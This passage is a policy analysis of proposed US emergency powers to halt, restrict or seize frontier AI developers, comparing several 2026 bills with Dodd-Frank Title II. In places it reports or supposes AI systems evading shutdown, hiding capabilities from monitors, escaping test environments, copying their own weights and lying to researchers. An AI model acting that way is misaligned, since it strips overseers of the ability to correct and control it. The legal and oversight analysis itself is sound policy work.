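An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give federal officials access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

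Export controls restrict the technology that a company may give to foreigners, including those in the United States. They can also affect American customers, because a company that cannot tell which users are foreign may have to cut off everyone.

A developer would find such an order hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. The developer could still argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it probably could not get a judge to review whether the decision was arbitrary. A company facing a Title II petition does get that review, though it is limited to 24 hours.

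Developers also don't know what would lead the government to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants federal rules for AI, writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

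The June order shows that officials can quickly stop the sale of a model under existing law, but not that they could take over the company or keep a model off the market for long if the developer opposed it.

### Five proposals compared

The table compares the June order with four bills and ARI's blueprint.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who decides | What a court may review | What the government gets | How it ends |
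|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June export-control order | No published criteria | Commerce Department | Probably only its legal authority and constitutional claims | Withdrawal of two models | When the department allows it; 19 days in this case |
| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary | The final order, with deference; before that, only some constitutional claims | A halt or limits on a model | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
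| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary | The order, under no stated standard | A slowdown or shutdown | No end date |
| ARI's blueprint | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior officials named in the law | Whether substantial evidence supports the order | A halt, a recall or specific safety measures | After 72 hours, unless the government goes to court |
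| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building superintelligence, or advanced AI without approval | A new AI department | Not covered in the sponsors' summary | A ban, a licensing system and access to laboratories | Never for the ban; when rules are ready for the pause |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | More than $200 million a year in AI revenue | Congress, for all such companies at once | Probably whether the law is constitutional | Half the shares, with votes and board seats | No end date |

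### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed emergency power is in the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

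The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of three kinds of conduct:

- the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
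- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- it evades the control of its developer or user

A developer could receive an order however much money it has, and bankruptcy alone would not be grounds for one. Lost share value does not count toward the $1 billion threshold, so a market crash caused by a model would qualify only if it also damaged other property.

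The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too imminent to wait. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on September 1, the developer has until September 11 to request a hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct. If the developer makes the request on the last day, the Secretary has until October 11 to decide. The provisional order lapses on October 16 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order issued on October 11 would last until January 9, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, for 90 days each, by making a new finding for each renewal.

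At the hearing, the developer gets all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. That is far more than a company can demand in the one day Title II allows, although the Secretary who issued the order also rules on it.

No court may review a provisional order until a final order replaces it. A developer could therefore lose the use of its best model for 45 days without a judge considering the evidence. If the Secretary then let the order lapse, a judge might never consider it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. That exception may not cover a developer that accepts the law but believes the Secretary used it as punishment for criticizing the President.

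Once an order is final, judicial review is broader than under Title II. The federal district court in Washington may consider the whole order, not just two findings as under Title II. It may set the order aside if it is arbitrary or "otherwise not in accordance with law", words that Congress left out of Title II. The judge has no fixed deadline for ruling and may suspend an order found to be unlawful. The order stays in force while the judge decides, so delay helps the government, as it does under Title II, but only until the 90 days run out.

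The Secretary also may not issue another provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different, whereas Title II lets the government refile without limit.

### One key instead of three

An order under the FRONTIER Act needs only the approval of the Commerce Secretary, whom the President can fire at will. No independent board votes on it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, but does not need the Under Secretary's approval.

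This makes the power faster to use and easier to abuse. The sponsors rely on other checks. The Secretary must send each order to four congressional committees within three days and publish final orders, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Unlike Title II, the bill does not ban disclosing the case, so a developer that thought an order was political could say so on the day it arrived.

The bill would also give officials much of the information they would need. Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one. Independent organizations licensed by the government would assess the largest developers at least every six months. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. These duties would give the Commerce Department something like the access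 bank examiners have. Developers could probably challenge the duties in court before any emergency.

One clause, which seems to be a response to the June export-control order, would make the new power the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other action taken substantially on that ground. The clause may be easy to avoid, because an official could say that an export order was meant to keep technology from a foreign rival. A judge would then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial reason for the order.

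### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced an AI "kill switch" bill in the House. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the power as covering models that the government deems too dangerous. OpenAI had recently admitted that its models had got out of control and hacked into a major repository of computer code, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Moran said AI would keep advancing, "and it should".

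The wording of the bill is narrower than that. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Homeland Security Secretary may act only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has a veto. A covered incident is any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
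- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second item requires any harm. An AI agent that deleted one log entry to hide a mistake might meet the third, so officials could find a covered incident quite often. The order must be "proportionate" to the incident, which guards against overreaction. For instance, it could suspend one customer's account instead of shutting down the whole model.

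But the Secretary could not act on a prediction, even a well-founded one. Tests showing that a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen would not count as a covered incident. The definition also excludes anything a model does during structured testing, so if a model tried to disable its shutdown mechanism in a test, the Secretary would have to wait until it did so elsewhere. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes power over a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the emergency clause grants only part of that power.

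The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, but only if the company makes the technology available to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill might therefore not cover a developer that kept its most dangerous model for its own staff, unless the Department of Homeland Security changed the definitions, which the bill requires it to update every year.

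The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the shutdown continues in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline or standard of review for that court, so the judges would probably use the ordinary arbitrary and capricious test. The bill does not bar the judges from suspending the order while they hear the case.

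The bill sets no end date for the order and no procedure for lifting it once the problem is fixed, so an order could last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day.

### ARI's 72-hour order

ARI would reserve emergency orders for dangers that its proposed safety standards had failed to anticipate. Its blueprint covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Senior officials named in the law could halt development, internal use or release, recall a model already in use, or order specific safety measures.

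An order takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If the government asks, the order stays in force during an expedited review, but it ends if the court does not rule within a fixed period, whose length ARI does not specify. To extend the order, the judge must find "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. The losing side can appeal in the normal way.

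This reverses Title II in two ways. The government acts first and goes to court afterward, and if the judge does not rule within the fixed period, the company wins. The second difference removes the strongest Article III objection to Title II, but it could also let a dangerous model return to use because the court was slow. This could happen if, for example, experts needed a month to assess whether a model could design a pathogen. The risk would depend heavily on the length of the fixed period.

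The Senate's April 2010 draft of Title II used the "substantial evidence" test, which often leads to the same result as the arbitrary and capricious test when a judge reviews facts. ARI's version is harder for the government to satisfy mainly because the judge must find evidence of the harm itself, which no judge considers under Title II.

The blueprint contains a second power to halt development, which may be more important. Developers would have to state in their safety plans the conditions under which they would stop. If the adequacy of a safety measure is disputed, ARI wants development or deployment to halt until the dispute is resolved. The 72-hour limit applies to emergency orders, so it might not apply to these halts. A regulator that wanted to stop a developer for months might then do better to dispute a safety measure than to declare an emergency.

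ARI proposes that the whole plan expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. The plan is a blueprint rather than a bill, so others would have to draft the legal wording.

### Banning superintelligence and licensing the rest

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) on September 23. The bill would make federal control of advanced AI development routine rather than an emergency measure.

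Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would permanently ban such systems and would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules.

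The first definition may be too broad. It requires only human-level performance over a "broad range" of tasks, and a court could reasonably find that models already on sale meet it. Because the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, the government would then have to destroy products that millions of people use.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, under the rules that would follow the pause, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the draft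 would give the head of the department complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure and the power to change the definition of "advanced" AI over time.

People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The phrase usually means that the government dissolves a company. If it means that here, the bill is closer to Title II than its other provisions suggest, because someone would have to wind up the company, pay its creditors and dispose of its models. The summary doesn't specify who would do this or what a court could review beforehand.

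Casar argued that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Some AI company employees agree with the sponsors. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

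### Half of every large AI company

On June 18, six days after the export-control order, Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the public half the shares of every company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. The bill covers model developers, chipmakers, data center operators and makers of advanced robots. Some companies would first have to split off their AI business, and the government would then take half of the new company.

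The transfer is a tax that companies pay in newly issued shares. A developer with 1 billion shares would issue another billion and hand them to the Treasury. An investor who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent. If the company was worth $400 billion, the old shareholders' combined stake would fall to $200 billion, and the company would receive nothing in return.

A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. Many shareholders don't vote, however, so the commission would usually prevail. Its directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

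Sanders presents this partly as a safety measure. He argues in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share its benefits and "must have the ability to slow it down". The bill notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public wealth funds. However, a company can support a fund without supporting this transfer, since a fund can hold shares without giving the government control.

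Opponents argue that government control would do harm even if the directors meant well. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives, deprive consumers and businesses of new products, and slow innovation. One reason to take this seriously is that the same commission would hold half of every competing developer. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors' conduct, but a single owner has less reason to want one of its companies to take business from another.

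The design is also vulnerable to a Supreme Court ruling issued 11 days after Sanders introduced the bill. *Trump v. Slaughter* struck down the kind of protection the bill gives commissioners, whom the President could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If that ruling applies here, a President could fire commissioners over their votes. The President would have to choose replacements from lists supplied by congressional leaders, but a court might reject that limit too. The President might then have great influence over all the AI companies in which the bill is meant to give the public a voice.

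The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law as unconstitutional, but does not predict who would win. Calling the transfer a tax helps the government, because courts seldom treat a tax as a taking that requires compensation. Challengers would probably reply that taking half of a company is confiscation, even if the law calls it a tax. They could also argue that it is a tax on property itself, and that the Constitution would therefore require Congress to divide it among the states by population.

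A government can also acquire shares by negotiation, which is less coercive. The Congressional Research Service lists deals in which federal agencies have invested in producers of semiconductors, critical minerals and quantum computers. President Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes in AI companies with the industry, though he had released no details by July. A negotiated stake would avoid most of the constitutional problems, but a company could refuse to sell.

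### Whether to take control or order a halt

A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would have federal officials propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", according to the text on congress.wiki. The bill would not itself authorize a takeover.

The argument for going beyond a halt is that a halt leaves the model with people the government doesn't trust. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk can come from how a developer stores a model, but the Secretary may suspend only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could forbid a developer to use a model until it improved its security, but could not remove the files or send in guards. If the danger was that an employee would sell a copy to a foreign government, the order might come too late to help. The AI Kill Switch Act likewise requires the company to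 preserve the model's files, which helps investigators but leaves the files with the company.

Criminal penalties narrow this gap. Anyone who willfully broke an order under the FRONTIER Act could spend ten years in prison. The order would also apply to the developer's affiliates and successors, and to models built by modifying the original. The penalties would probably work against a large company with managers to jail and assets to lose, but less well against one employee who planned to leave the country.

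A government that takes control of a developer also controls its model. Officials who thought a system too dangerous for a company to run might decide to run it themselves, for surveillance or cyberattacks. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so its safeguards would not cover that danger. A halt does not create that temptation, and it is much easier to reverse than a takeover. If the government orders a halt by mistake, the developer loses weeks of sales but keeps its staff, customers and plans.

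Buying shares is a poor substitute for either measure in an emergency, because the commission in Sanders's bill would have to win votes and elect directors, who would then instruct managers. The commission might still make emergencies rarer, because the directors it elected would learn about problems from inside the company.

### The bills after the November elections

None of the four bills had a clear path through the Republican-controlled Congress, which ends in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, and the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* (2026) lists it as bipartisan. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that Sanders's share bill went to committee the day he introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called that bill unlikely to become law under Republican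 control, and Cappelletti considered the superintelligence ban unlikely to pass for the same reason.

Democrats won the midterm elections, and Wilkins reports that the incoming majority wants to restrain the AI industry. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence on "day one". Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, complained that Republicans had let the industry "run wild". Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

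The change of majority improves the chances of all four bills, though not equally. Wilkins doubts whether moderate Democrats will support the superintelligence ban. President Trump can veto any of the bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he describes its development as a race with China. A bill with Republican sponsors, such as the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act, therefore seems more likely to become law than either of Sanders's bills.

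The President may also see little reason to sign even a moderate bill. His administration has already stopped one developer's models without publishing its criteria, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require it to give reasons, meet deadlines and defend its orders in court. Developers might want the law for those same reasons, since without it they would remain subject to the power the government used in June.

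## Replacing insolvency with danger to national security

The government could not use Title II against Anthropic today, however dangerous its models became. Anthropic earns its money from AI, so it falls far short of the requirement that 85 percent of a company's revenue be financial. It is also far from default. By the end of its first day of public trading, November 19, 2026, investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A high share price does not prove that Anthropic can pay its bills, but it has just sold about $81 billion of shares and is unlikely to run out of cash soon.

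Congress could drop the 85 percent rule with a short amendment. The insolvency requirement would be much harder to remove, because other parts of Title II make sense only if the company is failing. None of the 2026 bills would remove it, so anyone considering the change has to reason from the statute and from older laws about dangerous property.

### What insolvency does in Title II

A judge can check whether a company is insolvent. Calder's accounts would show whether it had the cash to pay its lenders on Wednesday. The value of its loans was harder to settle, but that dispute was still about a number, and both sides would agree on what kind of evidence mattered. Requiring insolvency also limits which companies the government can seize, because a President who dislikes a company's politics cannot make it insolvent by signing a finding.

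Insolvency also makes the result fairer to shareholders, who have little left to lose. Section 5384 of the U.S. Code requires that creditors and shareholders "bear the losses" of the company, which assumes there are losses. Insolvency also justifies liquidation, because a company that cannot pay its debts will probably go through bankruptcy or be sold anyway, so Title II mostly changes who takes charge and how fast.

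All of this weakens when the complaint is that a solvent company is dangerous. In June, officials and developers disagreed about how dangerous the same models were. Anthropic and OpenAI called the government's restrictions excessive for the safety problems it had identified, Claims Journal reported. Financial accounts could not settle that disagreement. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have outside assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they value the benefits differently.

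The shareholders of a solvent developer have a great deal to lose. Anthropic's first-day value was two and a half times the size of the rescue fund that Congress created in 2008. Fortune reported that by December 4, 15 days later, the shares stood about 45 percent above their offer price, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion. If the government had to pay for the company, the bill could differ by more than $400 billion depending on which of those two dates a court used.

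Liquidation is the part of the template least suited to national security dangers. A receiver is supposed to sell the company's assets for as much as possible, and a developer's most valuable asset may be the dangerous model. Selling it would pass the danger to the buyer. Closing the company would also end products that had raised no concerns and scatter the engineers who best understood the problem.

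### Laws that already allow it

Solvency has never protected an owner from every kind of seizure. In 1906, inspectors came to seize poultry from a Chicago warehouse because the meat was allegedly rotten, regardless of whether the warehouse could pay its debts.

A closer comparison is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets federal regulators immediately retake a company's plutonium or enriched uranium when they revoke its nuclear license. If they find a case "of extreme importance" to national defense or public safety, they can take the material, or enter the plant and run it, before the hearings and court review that administrative law normally requires. The government must pay just compensation for using the plant. When Congress has declared war or a national emergency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency* provides for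 suspending a license, recapturing material, ordering a plant to operate, and sending people into the plant.

Congress has therefore already let officials take control from a solvent company because of danger, with no finding about its finances. But the precedent is weaker for AI developers, because nuclear operators accept the conditions of a license and AI developers have no such license. The government also owned all this material when Congress passed the act, which is why the statute uses the word "retaking". And officials can weigh plutonium to confirm that they have all of it, but they have no similar way to confirm that they have every copy of a computer file.

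In both examples the law mainly targets the dangerous thing. The Supreme Court called the shutdown of the rest of the Chicago warehouse indefensible, and the Atomic Energy Act provides compensation for the use of a plant without dissolving the company that owns it. This suggests that a danger test fits an order about one model better than it fits the seizure of a whole firm.

### Four possible triggers

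A new law would need a trigger that a judge could check quickly and that officials could not easily interpret too broadly. The table compares four candidates.

| Trigger | Clarity | Likely proof | Room for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured capability | Good only if the law names the test and the score | Results from an independent laboratory | Large, because many developers may qualify at once |
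| A security breach | Fairly good | Network logs, or copies found elsewhere | Moderate, because small breaches are common |
| Loss of control of a model | Poor in the current bills, but fixable | A failed attempt to shut the model down | Moderate |
| Defiance of a lawful order | Very good | The order, and evidence that the company ignored it | Depends on which orders officials may give |

A capability trigger would rely on unfinished tests, although it looks the most scientific. Suppose the law allowed a seizure once a model could guide a novice through half the steps of making a pathogen. A model might score 52 percent in one laboratory and 47 percent in another, so whether the government could seize the company would depend on which laboratory it had hired. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposed federal framework and found its measurement methods and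 threshold definitions far less developed than its other parts.

Congress could use a trigger that is easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. Several bills identify frontier models this way. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Requiring that approval is a good guard against abuse. But ARI calls computing power an imperfect proxy, because better methods let developers get the same capability from less of it. Computing thresholds are useful for deciding which companies to watch, but crossing one doesn't show that a company has become dangerous.

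A breach is easier to prove. The FRONTIER Act already requires developers to report unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as well as their modification or theft. But that definition is much too broad a trigger for seizure, since it would cover an employee who opened the wrong folder. Seizing a company because its weights were stolen would also punish the victim of a crime, and companies might not report thefts if they expected to be seized as a result. A workable trigger would probably require that the theft be ongoing and that the company be unable or unwilling to stop it.

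The bills are vaguest about loss of control. The FRONTIER Act lists it as a reportable incident without defining it. The AI Kill Switch Act, also in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies the term to any case where a system pursues an unintended goal, including when it gains access to its own weights without permission. After OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control its access. A model that nobody could find or switch off would be a harder problem.

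That distinction would make a better legal test than an unintended goal. Officials could ask the developer to list every running copy and stop them all while an inspector watched. If the developer could not, the government would have evidence that a judge could quickly understand. However, a deceptive model might pass the test by letting itself be stopped on the day of the inspection. In an experiment that Fortune describes, Claude 3 Opus copied what it took to be its own weights to another server and then lied to researchers posing as its developers.

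Defiance of an order is the simplest trigger to prove, but the court still has to decide whether the order was lawful. If officials can order almost anything, they can provoke defiance whenever they want, so this trigger restrains them only to the extent that their power to issue orders is limited.

### Four invented developers

Marlow is solvent, and someone is stealing its best model. According to logs, 600 of the model's 2,000 gigabytes have gone to a foreign server over three days. Marlow's managers won't disconnect the storage system because that would cut off paying customers. At the present rate the thief needs another week, so there is time for a 24-hour hearing, although the thief could speed up. Marlow meets the breach trigger, but the remedy is to disconnect the system and guard the files. Replacing the board would add little unless the board was helping the thief.

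An internal research model at Pellworth has twice escaped its test environment and copied itself to other machines, and the company's engineers disagree about whether they have found every copy. This is the most frightening of the four cases. It is also the one where a seizure might do the most harm, because the people who could find the copies all work for Pellworth. If they cooperate, ordering the company to shut down the machines and admit inspectors would be better than changing its ownership. If the managers keep the model running because they are close to a breakthrough, there is a strong argument for removing them.

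Orrin has refused a contract that would let the military use its model to select targets without human approval. Nothing has leaked or escaped. A good trigger should not apply here, since the military's wish to use a model is not evidence that the model is unsafe in Orrin's hands. But the Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to give priority to some defense contracts, so officials could get around this limit by issuing such an order and calling Orrin's refusal defiance. Congress could prevent this by counting only defiance of safety orders made under the new law, preferably after a court had upheld them.

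Dunmore is bankrupt and owns a model that can design weapons. Title II does not apply because Dunmore is not a financial company. A bankruptcy trustee must therefore raise as much money as he can for the creditors. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* explains that a trained model may be the most valuable thing such a company owns, and that buyers face unusual risks. For instance, owners of licensed training data may cancel their licenses, and no court has decided whether the model remains usable if they do. When a sale involves personal data, the court can appoint a privacy ombudsman, who reports on the sale but cannot veto it. The trustee has no comparable adviser on weapons. A federal committee can block some foreign purchases, but it cannot block a sale to a careless American buyer.

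| Developer | Dangerous capability | Security breach | Lost control | Defied a safety order | Least drastic measure likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow | Yes | Yes | No | Not yet | Disconnect and guard the model's files |
| Pellworth | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Not yet | Shut down the machines and inspect |
| Orrin | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| Dunmore | Yes | No | No | No | Take custody of the model and let bankruptcy handle the rest |

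The capability trigger applies to all four developers, including Orrin, so on its own it would let officials choose which one to seize based on dislike. The other three triggers don't cover Orrin, but they also don't cover Dunmore, which can no longer afford to look after what it owns. A law for AI developers might therefore need to keep insolvency as an additional ground that applies only when the company also holds a dangerous model.

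For solvent developers, a model's capability seems most useful as one part of the test for seizure. The government might have to show that a model could cause severe harm, that a breach or loss of control has made the harm likely, and that the developer cannot or will not fix the problem under a lesser order. The third requirement resembles Title II's finding that no private alternative could prevent the default. The judge may not review that finding under Title II, but in an AI case the third requirement would be the most important one to review.

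### Who could hold the three keys

Title II requires approval from three bodies with different jobs. The FDIC, for instance, would have to run the receivership, so it has a reason to refuse one that would not work. A similar division for AI would need an expert body to judge the danger, a custodian to judge whether it could handle the model, and a cabinet secretary to decide.

The obvious expert body is the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it is poorly equipped for the role. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has stopped publishing its research. Two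 former officials said that its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Some people think this arrangement could bring the center more prominence and money, but it makes an independent vote hard to imagine.

More money would help the center but would not be enough. Representative Obernolte proposed raising its funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what the center needed, FedScoop reported. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the center's present duties are not written into law, so a bigger budget might not give it the authority to do its job. Outsiders also can't easily judge the government's testing. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

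If the center and the Commerce Secretary each had a vote, the Commerce Department would have two of the three votes, as the Treasury does under Title II when the target is an insurer.

Spreading the keys among cabinet departments would not help much. According to Transformer, the officials who reportedly weighed in when the White House first responded to Anthropic's Mythos model included the Treasury and Commerce Secretaries and the national cyber director. The President can fire all of them. Cabinet secretaries may still differ in their judgment. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quoted a source who saw Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had openly disdained Anthropic. The Orrin case is a good reason not to give a key to the Defense Department, which would be judging a supplier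 that had disappointed it.

Another possibility is a nongovernmental body. Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates brokerage firms under SEC supervision. Lawfare traces the idea from an April 2026 proposal by one of its contributors to Google's framework in June and then to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wants independent technical experts to review models, with developers paying for the talent and computing power.

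Such a board could probably hire better people than the Commerce Department can, and the President might find it harder to control. But letting the board vote on a seizure would be risky. The target's competitors would fund it, and they might gain customers if the target closed, or might protect the target for fear of being seized next. Courts might also object to a private body holding a veto over the use of federal force. It would be safer to require a published finding from the board's experts before officials could act, and to leave the decision to people whom voters can hold responsible.

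### Who could take custody

The FDIC makes a credible receiver because it has long practice at closing banks and prepares before companies fail. Examiners visit the largest banks continually, so regulators know a good deal about a company before they have to take it over. Title I of Dodd-Frank also requires the largest bank groups to write "living wills", plans for their own rapid and orderly failure in bankruptcy. A living will sets out which subsidiary owns which business, which contracts might end and how essential services would continue. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can reject a plan that isn't credible, and in April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans of five of the biggest US banks.

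A developer's living will could list every copy of each dangerous model, who has access to it, how to shut it down and which hospitals or power companies depend on it. It could also name the engineers a custodian would need and set aside money to pay them. Writing the plan would be useful even if nobody seized the company, because a developer that could not list its copies would discover a serious problem.

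The 2026 bills include parts of this preparation. The AI Kill Switch Act would direct the Homeland Security Secretary to consider requiring developers to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier model. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish how they protect their weights and respond to incidents. Neither provision would require a plan for an outsider to take over a developer. ARI's proposal is closer to the FDIC's preparation because it would create a standing team of examiners modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

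The FDIC could pay Dunmore's creditors but would have little idea how to handle Pellworth's model. The Energy Department's national laboratories look like better custodians. They have secure buildings, powerful computers and staff with security clearances, and some have long experience guarding nuclear weapons designs. ARI also suggests that federal AI examiners could use a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules. The laboratories have no experience running a consumer business, so this choice makes sense only if the custodian takes control of the model but not the company.

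A custodian cannot force a firm's employees to stay. Most employees of a failed bank stay while the FDIC pays them, but a leading AI researcher can find another job quickly and may hold most of her wealth in the company's shares. Liquidation would wipe out those shares, and with them her main reason to stay. If Pellworth's engineers left for a competitor, the government would own a model it could not understand or contain.

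### Liquidation, conservatorship and custody of one model

Liquidation suits only Dunmore. Suppose Dunmore owes its creditors $10 billion, its model would sell for $3 billion, and its other assets would sell for $5 billion. If the government keeps the model off the market, creditors receive 50 cents on the dollar instead of 80. If the new law copied Title II's Chapter 7 minimum, someone would have to pay creditors the missing $3 billion. Congress could avoid that cost by banning the sale of such models in advance, because the model would then have brought nothing in Chapter 7 either. Creditors who had lent money before the ban would certainly object, with some justification.

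Conservatorship better suits a solvent company whose managers cannot be trusted. The conservator would take over from Pellworth's board, stop the model, keep paying staff and suppliers, and eventually hand the business back. Shareholders would keep their shares, though probably at a lower price. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives some support for intervening at the company level, since it argues that a law on frontier AI should target large developers rather than models or uses. If a company's judgment is the problem, it may respond to the confiscation of one model by building the next just as carelessly. But Carnegie's proposal concerns regulation, a much smaller step than taking control.

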